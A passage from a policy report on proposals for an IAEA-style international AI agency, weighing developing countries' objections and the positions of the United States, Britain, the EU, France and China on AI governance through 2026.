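An agency could avoid the NPT's division by using a training-compute threshold instead of a date. An Indian developer that crossed the threshold would face the same audits as OpenAI, and could release its model if it passed. Developers in most developing countries would also be some way below the threshold. Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit*, a commentary that appeared before GPT-5, implies that Indian language models then took about 10^23 calculations to train. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. That gap may not spare developers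 from audits for long, because by most estimates OpenAI's training runs grew nearly a hundredfold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023.

The same commentary proposed an "inverse" NPT. India would rally developing countries behind a worldwide cap of 10^28 calculations for training a model. The cap would initially last ten years, with a review every five, and auditors would enforce it. Only the leaders would come near the cap, so everyone else could catch up. But developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of computing, so a fixed cap would restrain them less each year. The commentary also conceded that India was more likely to run short of money, energy, hardware and skilled people than to reach the limit.

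Whether an agency would make the lead permanent therefore depends on its powers. Mandatory model testing adds costs for everyone, and a cap holds back the leaders. A ban on transferring chips or model weights to new countries, which is non-proliferation in the strict sense, would protect the lead. The objection is much stronger against such a ban than against verification in general.

Jaishankar said in December that countries leading in AI might be tempted to turn their advantage into outcomes, but that the spread of technology was a leveller (Laskar, 2026, *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships*).

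### Benefits that may not arrive

In January 2026 the Group of 77 and China told the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue that talks on AI governance must come with financing, training and technology transfer (Group of 77 and China, 2026). Uruguay, speaking for the bloc at the Geneva meeting in July, said that "governance alone is not enough" (Group of 77 and China, 2026).

The bloc had reason to be wary, because governments had already promised this kind of help in very weak terms. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. China had proposed it and more than 140 countries had co-sponsored it, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), encourages richer countries to train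 staff, share knowledge and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so a supplier that dislikes the terms can refuse. It created no fund, and it asked the Secretary-General to use existing resources to report on developing countries' difficulties. Two months later negotiators dropped the $100 million target from the Global Digital Compact.

In February 2026, India became the first developing country to host a summit in the series that began at Bletchley. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described how the summits had moved from the existential risks of frontier AI to AI's practical effects, the subject India wanted. Yet the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) contained no promise of money or computing power. The participants only "take note of" a charter on access to AI resources, which they call voluntary and non-binding. The declaration also covers a shared library of safety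 tools, a network of scientific institutions and a guide to training workers, all of them voluntary. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* noted that many of India's priorities had ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives.

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the best reply to this objection, because it shows that an agency with inspectors can also deliver benefits to many poor countries. The programme helps about 150 countries and territories with work such as radiotherapy, crop breeding and groundwater studies. Pakistan receives this help although it never joined the NPT.

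IAEA members must contribute to the regular budget, which covers most of the cost of safeguards, but technical cooperation depends largely on a voluntary fund. A rich state can therefore cut its contribution to the fund without reducing the money for inspections. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would have less secure funding for helping states than for checking them. In Geneva, the Group of 77 asked only for "innovative voluntary financing options". The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, went further in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which called on governments to make technology transfer mandatory.

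AI also makes the exchange harder than it was with nuclear technology. A radiotherapy machine does not help a hospital build a bomb, but a model good enough to run a country's health records may also be good at breaking into them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* describes benefit-sharing as a balance between wide access and non-proliferation. An agency could fairly safely offer time on shared computers, training for national evaluators, and models that had passed its tests. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reported that two networks of campaign groups had proposed something of this kind, a public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use through linked centres.

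A country with no frontier developer could agree to declare its large data centres and report serious incidents in return for a fixed number of computing hours each year. The same budget would fund the computing hours and the inspectors. If members stopped paying, inspections would lose funding along with the computing hours, which would give the country some protection against cuts.

An agency with a fund for developing members would still not satisfy everyone. BRICS leaders and the South Centre both want more open-source AI, because adapting a free model is often the cheapest way for a poor country to build its own services. If the agency restricted the release of powerful open models, its developing members could lose more than they gained from the fund.

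### Chip controls without consent

On 8 May 2026 the Group of 77 and China (2026) warned that measures restricting the flow of technology "risk widening the AI divide and must be carefully examined". In 2025 BRICS leaders had asked for easier access to "critical components", which would include advanced chips. American export controls are the obvious example of such restrictions, though neither text names the United States. These controls affect China most, so the complaint serves China as well as the poorer members of the bloc.

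Other countries have come close to facing such limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including India and Brazil. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, just before companies had to comply. The buyers had not agreed to the caps and had no vote on removing them.

India has since sought protection from the United States. In February 2026, during its own summit, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on supply chains for chips and critical minerals. On 25 June S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry, said American officials had assured him that access to AI technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (ETV Bharat, *Assured That Access To AI Tech Once Provided Will Not Be Cut-Off*, 2026). That same month, a US directive about foreign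 users had led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, which showed that access could be lost. A spoken assurance gives India little to rely on if American policy changes. CircleID's *AI the squandered opportunity in India* warned that India's membership of the pact would affect other developing countries, particularly Brazil.

Supporters of an agency can answer this objection by arguing that a country that dislikes the present export controls should want an agency. Export controls are decisions by one government, whereas a treaty could set conditions in advance and let every state that met them buy chips.

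Nuclear history gives only partial support to this argument. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets its own rules on whom its members may supply. IAEA inspections were already in place, but they did not stop exporters from adding restrictions. In 2008, however, India won an exemption from the group's rules by agreeing to put its civilian reactors under IAEA safeguards, after the United States had pressed the other exporters to accept the deal. A small country could not count on such help, so it would need the treaty itself to allow members in good standing to buy chips. OpenAI's 2023 plan included no such provision.

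### Inspectors for the weak only

India's objection to unequal inspection comes from nuclear policy. In October 2026 Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that India wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through a "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable" process that treated all states equally (Indian Defense News, *India Urges Legally Binding Nuclear Disarmament Framework At UN*, 2026). He discussed AI only as a danger in nuclear command systems. But because India applies this standard to nuclear weapons, it will probably apply it to an AI inspectorate too.

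The complaint is accurate about the NPT. Of the treaty's parties, only the five nuclear-weapon states can choose which of their civilian sites to offer for IAEA safeguards, and the agency inspects few of those sites.

If an AI agency inspected only very large training runs, the burden of inspection would probably fall mostly on the United States and China, the reverse of the non-proliferation model. About 90% of the largest supercomputers' computing power is in those two countries, so the agency would have little to inspect elsewhere, and a member such as Kenya might never receive an inspector.

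This works only if the two leading countries join. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). If the agency began without the United States, its members would accept duties that the country with three-quarters of the computing power had refused. Inspectors might even visit data centres that American companies had built in some member states, while the same companies' sites in Texas remained closed to them.

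A treaty could guard against this by stating in its first article that it would take effect only after the leading AI powers had ratified it. The IAEA's Statute similarly required ratification by some of the nuclear powers of the 1950s. The two campaign networks in Lean's article suggested another remedy, though for AI cooperation in general. They wanted to adopt the climate policy principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties and rich countries have heavier ones. In an agency, that could mean that states with frontier developers paid most of the budget and faced most of the checks.

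### The 118 absent states

In its final report, published in September 2024, the Advisory Body counted which countries had joined seven prominent initiatives on AI governance. Only seven of the UN's 193 members had joined all of them, and 118, mostly developing countries, had joined none, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). The seven were the members of the G7.

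In May 2026 the Group of 77 called any approach that excludes most of the world's people "neither sustainable nor acceptable". The South Centre told the Geneva meeting that talks on AI governance would be legitimate only if developing countries had an equal voice.

The count is a fair measure of who wrote the early texts, but it partly reflects the choice of initiatives. The sample included a statement by G7 ministers and the OECD's AI principles, so it was likely to favour members of those groups. The count also makes developing countries look more uniformly absent than they were. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all took part in the Bletchley summit, and Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa joined the G20's AI principles in 2019. None of the seven initiatives set up an agency, so an agency's rules are still undecided.

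Attendance has since improved a great deal. Delegations from 163 countries took part in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In April the Group of 77 and China (2026) asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend. But attending does not give a government staff who can debate testing methods. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, told the Security Council in September 2025 that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the regulations they needed, according to an Associated Press article carried by WSOC-TV.

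The IAEA offers a precedent for sharing power, though not equally. Each member has one vote in its General Conference, which elects 22 of the Board's 35 members. The outgoing Board picks the other 13, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology. India has sat on the Board from the beginning even though it rejects the NPT, so a state can help run an inspectorate while refusing rules that most others must follow. For AI, a similar formula would give the United States and China permanent influence and most African states an occasional turn on the board.

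### An agency, or an agency on these terms?

Most of these complaints are about the terms of an agency. A treaty could fund benefits from compulsory contributions, promise access to chips, put the heaviest checks on the leaders in AI and give every state a vote. A government that objected only to unequal treatment would then have little reason to stay out.

Some demands would still conflict with this model. BRICS leaders wrote that global governance must respect sovereignty and operate under national regulatory frameworks. The South Centre wants national rules that work together without being uniform, and the Group of 77 asks for "policy space", the freedom to choose one's own policies. A single threshold above which inspectors may examine any model in any country would limit that freedom, even if the benefits were generous. Unlike Russia's 2023 position, these texts do not reject such a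 rule outright, but the countries behind them would find it hard to accept.

The texts also contain some support for stronger oversight. In May 2026 the Group of 77 wrote that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks" and that AI should be verifiable, although the passage is mainly about bias, surveillance and discrimination. The South Centre said that developing countries lack, among other things, the ability to test and verify AI systems. It wanted national institutions to have that ability, but an international agency could also supply it.

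In July, however, the Group of 77 told the Geneva meeting that governments had built the institutions and that the next challenge was to put them to work. It supported the UN's panel and wanted the Dialogue to become the UN's main platform on AI, but it did not ask for a body with powers to verify. BRICS leaders took a similar position, backing the panel and the Dialogue in a July 2025 statement. In September 2026 they committed to carrying out that statement, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026).

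These countries also differ on military AI. The July 2024 resolution and the BRICS statement both exclude it, but in September 2025 Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, asked the Security Council to take the lead in keeping military AI under human oversight. At the same debate, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism" and called for partnerships that would spread the benefits of AI. An agency confined to civilian AI might help with Somalia's concern but would not address Sierra Leone's.

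The African Union's continental AI strategy, which its ministers endorsed in July 2024, leans towards Somalia's concern. Most of the plan is about development, and risk is one of its five areas, alongside the benefits of AI, African capabilities, investment and cooperation.

### Where the larger states stand

The table compares eight states' links to three groups or texts. No single link shows whether a government wants inspectors. BRICS (2025) distinguishes full members from partner countries, which take part in some of the group's work.

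| State | Among the first 22 signatories of the Call for Control, September 2026 | Listed as endorsing the New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Yes | No | Member |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Partner |
| India | No | Yes | Member |
| Brazil | No | Yes | Member |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | Member |
| Nigeria | No | No | Partner |
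| Pakistan | No | No | No |

The New Delhi column uses a list of 89 countries and organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91, so a "no" in that column may only mean that a government signed late. The Call for Control also remained open to more leaders, according to the President of the Republic of Finland.

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed the Call for Control nine days after BRICS leaders had renewed their commitment to UN-centred governance and wider access to AI. The United Arab Emirates, another BRICS member, also signed. Both governments evidently saw no conflict between the Call and the BRICS position. The Call was easier to reconcile with that position because it warned against widening the gap in access to AI, asked for evaluation expertise in every region, and committed signatories only to exploring an institution.

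India has been more cautious, and its officials have not all said the same thing. Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in November 2025, with human oversight and bans on some criminal uses. At the New Delhi summit three months later, Altman again raised the idea of an IAEA for AI, but the summit's declaration doesn't mention one. Krishnan said in June 2026 that it was "not yet time" to regulate AI, though India would not hesitate to do so if the need arose. In October, Jaishankar said India had a fairly good consensus that AI should have regulation and guardrails.

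Jaishankar found the nuclear comparison unconvincing because nuclear technology had "very limited users", whereas everyone would have a stake in AI, according to Business Today's *‘AI is mother of all technologies’*. This objection, like the Advisory Body's similar one in 2024, is weaker against an agency limited to frontier AI. India's support is at most qualified, since it backs the UN's weaker bodies and some kind of rules but has not asked for an international inspectorate.

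Brazil has spoken more readily about regulation. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said at the BRICS summit in July 2025 that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). On 22 September 2026, the day after the Call for Control appeared, he warned the General Assembly against technology without rules or ethical limits and asked it for regulation of AI and large technology companies. National laws, such as the AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in 2024, could meet that demand, so it does not commit Brazil to an international agency.

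The main evidence for Indonesia's position is joint texts. It joined BRICS in 2025, so it shares the group's support for a central UN role, and it endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Nigeria belongs to the Group of 77 and signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Both countries have therefore supported international work on AI that gave no outside body authority over them.

Pakistan, also a member of the Group of 77, has focused on military AI. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI could lower the threshold for using force, and called for a ban on military applications without meaningful human control. Verifying such a ban would require inspecting armed forces, which is more intrusive than anything in the Call for Control. Pakistan has kept its own nuclear weapons outside IAEA safeguards.

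## The United States, Britain and the EU, January 2025 to August 2026

Developing states' chances of getting the terms they wanted from an AI agency depended mainly on the United States. The Biden administration had backed voluntary standards and cooperation between national institutes. In December 2024 it made a Security Council briefing on AI the "signature event" of its month as Council president, according to the United Nations. In September 2025, a Trump administration official told the Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

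### Vance in Paris, February 2025

France and India co-hosted the third summit in the Bletchley series in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly help the companies already in the lead and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He complained that the EU's data protection law burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs, and warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

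Vance's remarks did not rule out light international standards. He said that the United States did not want to go it alone, and that trust between countries required "international regulatory regimes" that fostered AI instead of strangling it. He may only have meant that Europe should loosen its laws, since he went on to ask Europeans for more optimism and to invite other countries to copy the American model.

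Vance promised to work with allies to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities, and said that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long term", according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*. An agency open to all states would have to include some of those regimes.

The United States did not sign the Paris summit's joint statement (Associated Press, 2025), and neither did Britain. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including China, France and India, as signatories, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories supported the planned UN panel and dialogue, and praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Ministers at Seoul had aimed to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready for Paris, but the statement contains none. It also does not mention an agency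 for AI, so a government's refusal to sign is weak evidence of its view of one.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published a plan for American AI policy. Its introduction, reprinted in *Noteworthy* (2025) by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. On this view, standards follow from market share, so a country has little need to negotiate them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the plan would help ensure that the world "continues to run on American technology", according to SpaceDaily. In 2023 Altman had also expected American control of the supply chain to draw other countries in, but he wanted this to lead to global rules.

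The international part of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* covers biosecurity, exports of American AI to allies, tighter chip controls and Chinese influence in governance bodies. It also calls for the US government to be "at the forefront" of evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. The White House therefore accepted that governments should test frontier AI, but treated testing as a national task.

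*National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the plan's criticism that international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. The White House still wanted the United States to take a strong part in those bodies rather than leave them, because China might otherwise fill the gap. A month later, American diplomats let the General Assembly create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote.

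### Trump's offer on biological weapons

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. To do this, it would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", according to Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump*. He said he hoped the UN could play a "constructive role".

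The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. States spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

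Trump did not say what his system would examine, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious. Suppose a country declares a vaccine factory, and the software finds from satellite images and trade records that the factory is buying far more growth medium than its declared output needs. Inspectors would then have to visit the factory, which requires the host country's consent or a treaty that gives them a right of access. Other countries would also want to check any software the United States had written before they relied on accusations based on it.

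The offer was consistent with American policy on AI, because inspectors would have used AI, not inspected it. A country could accept AI-assisted checks on its laboratories and still refuse all outside checks on its AI developers. Trump did concede, though, that an international ban on a dangerous technology needs verification, which is also the main argument for an IAEA-style agency.

Kratsios did not mention the offer when he addressed the Security Council on AI the next day. The convention still had no inspectorate in August 2026.

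### Kratsios at the Security Council

President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea chaired the Council's debate on 24 September 2025. Guterres recalled that governments had responded to nuclear arms and the dangers of aviation by agreeing on rules and building institutions. He asked governments to support the panel and the Dialogue, to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control and to help poorer countries gain access to AI. He did not repeat his 2023 request for a new AI agency. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio said that any agreement on AI would have to be verifiable because countries might not trust each other, and that verification required new technology, as it had for nuclear weapons.

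Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", as quoted by Transformer. He said that broad overregulation encouraged centralisation, stifled innovation and made governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He said the way forward lay in the freedom of citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the sovereignty of nations rather than in "bureaucratic management". He also dismissed social equity, "so-called existential risk" and what he called climate catastrophism as ideological fixations.

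Jacob Helberg of the State Department wrote on social media that people who predict catastrophe always claim that preventing it requires a massive expansion of regulation. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, also posted on social media, equating world government and centralised control of AI with tyranny. The administration also argued that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

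None of the other fourteen Council members rejected global governance of AI. Russia had opposed supranational oversight in 2023, and its delegate said that its position had not changed. He nevertheless welcomed the panel and the Dialogue and wanted the UN to coordinate work on AI. He objected to the Council as a forum and to the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, which he considered too exclusive. Panama came closest to proposing an agency when it called for an international regulatory framework and independent audits of AI systems.

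### New Delhi and the alternative of partnerships

On 20 February 2026, eight days after the American vote against the UN panel's members, Kratsios spoke at the summit in New Delhi as head of the American delegation. He recalled that Vance had tried to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He then said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). His objection in September had been narrower, to control by international bodies rather than to global governance of any kind.

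Kratsios still called regulatory and other frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The United States endorsed the summit's declaration, although it had not endorsed the one in Paris. The New Delhi text was voluntary, so endorsing it was consistent with what Kratsios had said.

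Michael Kratsios offered other countries American technology. He said the United States wanted an AI ecosystem that worked with local languages and data "rather than imposing global standards", according to MLex's *US OSTP head promotes US tech adoption at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* also lists volunteer technical experts and financing through the World Bank and American lending agencies as part of the offer. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described the aim as "real AI sovereignty" in place of global governance.

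Helberg, by then under secretary of state for economic growth, developed this into an alternative on 25 June 2026 in Washington, at the second summit of Pax Silica, the supply-chain pact that India had joined in February. He said some governments wanted to build and control every layer of the technology within their own borders. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, with trusted partners specialising and competing together. He said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

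Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said that "we must dispel the myth" of global governance developing at the UN or in China's proposed AI organisation. Helberg did not mention the UN in the remarks that IANS quoted. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity at the summit, and ten new members joined Pax Silica, according to Tanner and colleagues.

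The partnership performs few of an agency's functions. It convenes governments and supports supply-chain projects, but it does not test models or set capability thresholds. Supporters of an agency may still be interested in one project, a platform the State Department planned, starting with Panama's ports, to record the origin of chips and speed up their shipment. An authority that tracked computing power, as OpenAI had proposed, would need such records. The State Department wanted them to make trade easier, and the plan gives inspectors no right to use them.

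### The administration's reasons

American officials gave five main reasons for rejecting global governance of AI. They offered a partnership instead, so they were defending a different way of organising international cooperation, not isolation.

Their most common reason was innovation. Vance's example was data protection law, which applies to companies of almost every size, whereas an agency that covered only the largest training runs would leave most small firms alone. The administration's conduct also suggests that some testing before release is compatible with innovation. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The scheme is voluntary and the order rules out compulsory licences, but a 30-day test takes just as long when an international body carries it out. Innovation is therefore a better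 argument against a slow agency, or one able to halt development, than against testing.

Competition with China was the main theme of the Action Plan. Officials feared that international bodies would give China influence over the rules, a worry that CEPA had also reported among American allies in 2024. But a country that fears a rival's AI has good reason to want inspectors in the rival's data centres. Export controls can slow Chinese developers, but they do not reveal what those developers are building. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA during the Cold War, although neither trusted the other. However, inspectors might carry secrets from American data centres to China, and Bengio acknowledged in 2025 that the technology to prevent mistrust from wrecking an agreement was still being developed. Fear of a rival's AI is therefore a clearer reason to invest in verification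 than to open an agency at once.

On sovereignty, the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took Kratsios to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy. But no treaty can bind the United States without its consent, and the country already lets the IAEA inspect some of its civilian nuclear sites. For other countries, sovereignty can be a reason to support an agency. A government that builds its public services on American models depends on decisions in Washington, as foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 discovered in June 2026. After that episode, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about access to American models, according to participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised. A treaty creating an agency could include a promise of access.

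Distrust of UN bodies was partly distrust of concentrated power. It is reasonable to fear tyranny from an agency able to stop any training run in the world, because whoever controlled it would be very powerful. There is little reason to fear it from the bodies the UN actually created, which a researcher at Chatham House called "mostly powerless", according to Semafor's *UN Security Council meets to discuss AI risks* (2025). Power can also become concentrated without an agency, and Bengio warned the Security Council that advanced AI could tip the balance towards a few companies or countries. A government that objects only to the UN could set up a verification body with its allies. The Pax Silica countries would be obvious candidates, but the United States did not propose such a body.

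Officials seldom said that regulators do not understand AI. Landau came closest when he said that "governments didn't build the frontier of technology here. Our companies did." AI differs in this respect from nuclear energy, where the IAEA could recruit people whom governments had trained. But companies know more than regulators partly because they can decide what to disclose, and an agency with a right of access would narrow that gap. The American and British institutes had shown that governments can hire capable testers. In May 2026 the American institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

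Kratsios's dismissal of existential risk may not last as long as the rest of the policy. Transformer quoted the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, who argued that the American approach had "a clear expiration date" because the country would want strong international mechanisms if AI systems kept getting more powerful. Domestic policy had started to change by June 2026, when Trump's executive order created a classified process for identifying the models that most concerned the government. But US foreign policy showed no similar change at the June summit. This report counts the United States as opposed to an IAEA-style agency from September 2025.

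### Britain

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal enough with the harder questions of national security. The refusal looked like support for Vance, but he had complained that governments were regulating too much, whereas Britain found the statement too vague. Ministers did not say what clearer global governance would look like, so their criticism cannot count as support for an agency.

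Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name brought Britain's language closer to the Trump administration's, but had less effect on the institute's possible role in international verification, because an inspectorate would most need its tests for weapons and hacking skills.

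David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, set out the British view at the Security Council in September 2025. He warned that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and might act on people's behalf, and that AI could lead to new chemical and biological weapons. He called for resilience, by which he meant learning to use AI tools and building them safely into society. He pointed to the AI Security Institute and to Bengio's international report, which has its secretariat in Britain. He did not ask for an agency, although OpenAI had proposed one for superintelligence in 2023.

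Britain also worked through agreements between institutes. A technology deal Britain signed with the United States in September 2025 provided for cooperation between British and American testers. That December the network of national institutes replaced "safety" in its name with a reference to measurement, evaluation and science, with Britain as its coordinator. This work could produce the common tests that Clark had found missing in 2023. Each institute would still depend on its own government for access to models, and none could examine a developer in another country without permission.

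Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, along with the rest of the G7. Its position was still qualified, and it supported shared evidence and national testing. Ministers had moved away from the 2023 ambitions of Sunak's allies, but they did not reject global governance in principle, as the United States did.

### European governments at the Security Council

The table lists what eight European governments asked for in the September 2025 debate on AI, from regular briefings to new mechanisms modelled on nuclear institutions.

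| Government | Main request | New international body |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Resilience and safe use | None mentioned |
| Denmark | A cohesive global framework for AI governance | Not specified |
| France | A common governance architecture based on international law and human rights | Supported the UN panel and Dialogue |
| Greece | New mechanisms, as earlier generations created for nuclear energy and arms control | Not specified |
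| Montenegro | Collective norms and guidelines | Welcomed the Global Dialogue |
| Poland | Rules on AI in armed conflict | A forum for sharing experience |
| Portugal | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | None mentioned |
| Slovenia | Regular briefings on AI by the Secretary-General | None mentioned |

Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, came closest to making the IAEA comparison. He said that the Security Council had to "rise to govern the age of AI" as it had once risen to the challenge of nuclear weapons. But he did not specify what the new mechanisms would do, and most of his speech was about security and defence. Greece's position is too vague to count as an endorsement of an agency with verification powers.

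### The EU and its AI Act

The EU signed the Paris statement and endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and at the Geneva dialogue in July 2026 the Commission supported the work of the UN's scientific panel. The EU thus backed shared evidence and regular meetings, the two weakest functions of an agency, and relied on its own law for the stronger ones.

In September 2025, two members of the European Parliament signed an appeal for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". They were Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist who had helped to negotiate the AI Act, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green. Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI developers also signed. Verification would need some outside body, so the appeal came closer to calling for an agency than the Commission's statements did. The two members signed as individuals, so they did not commit the Parliament.

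American pressure and European companies' complaints about costs also affected the AI Act. In 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Tanner and colleagues, they delayed the Act's duties for systems with high-risk uses, in areas such as recruitment and education, by 16 months. The separate rules for frontier models stayed in place, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

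These enforcement powers brought the Commission closer than any other body in the world to being an AI inspectorate with authority over foreign companies. They also meant the EU had less need for an international agency to protect its own market. That summer, European standards bodies approved their first standard to support the Act, and other countries could copy the standard without joining an international body.

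In June 2026 the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica at the summit where Landau called global governance at the UN a myth. Less than two weeks later, the Commission supported global governance at the UN in Geneva. Pax Silica deals with supply chains, so joining it did not commit the Europeans to Landau's view.

### France, from the Paris summit to Évian

France hosted the Paris summit under the title "AI Action", and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. The summit's most concrete result was a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, with help for developing countries. France also wanted international rules. Its delegate told the Security Council in September 2025 that competing sets of norms would deepen digital divides, so governments should build a common architecture. The only institutions he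 named were the UN panel and the Dialogue.

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the leaders at Évian from 15 to 17 June. It invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI, and they discussed regulation and AI infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea also joined the summit's discussions.

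On AI, the leaders agreed mainly about children. They wanted developers to adapt systems to the user's age and governments to act together against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also called for compatible rules among advanced economies instead of isolated national ones. They discussed sharing incident reports on frontier AI, which could have begun one of an agency's middle functions, but Tanner and colleagues record no new body to receive the reports.

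In May G7 ministers had updated the form companies use to report how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, but the leaders' texts at Évian did not mention the Hiroshima process. Up to the summer of 2026 France had thus taken a qualified position on an agency. It wanted common rules and supported the UN's weaker bodies, but had not said who should check that developers obeyed.

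## China's position and its proposed organisation

While the United States turned against global governance of AI, China kept calling for more of it. China voted for the members of the UN panel that American diplomats opposed, and in July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's government has not asked for an agency with inspectors in its main statements on AI, though some of the country's best-known AI scientists have come much closer to doing so.

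### From an "institution" to a "cooperation organisation"

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China supported "discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up "an international institution to govern AI". This is the closest China's official texts come to proposing an agency. The initiative does not say whether the institution would have any authority over states or companies.

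The initiative's other principles suggest what Beijing wanted from such an institution. The initiative called for testing based on levels of risk and for AI to remain under human control. It also said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and that suppliers must respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. An institution founded on these principles would have to deal with American export controls on chips as well as dangerous models.

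The Shanghai Declaration, which the World AI Conference issued on 4 July 2024, called for a global governance "mechanism" with the UN as the main channel. A mechanism can be as little as a regular meeting. The declaration also called for AI systems that people could review, monitor and trace, but it encouraged each country to write its own laws to suit its conditions. The UN had adopted China's capacity-building resolution three days earlier.

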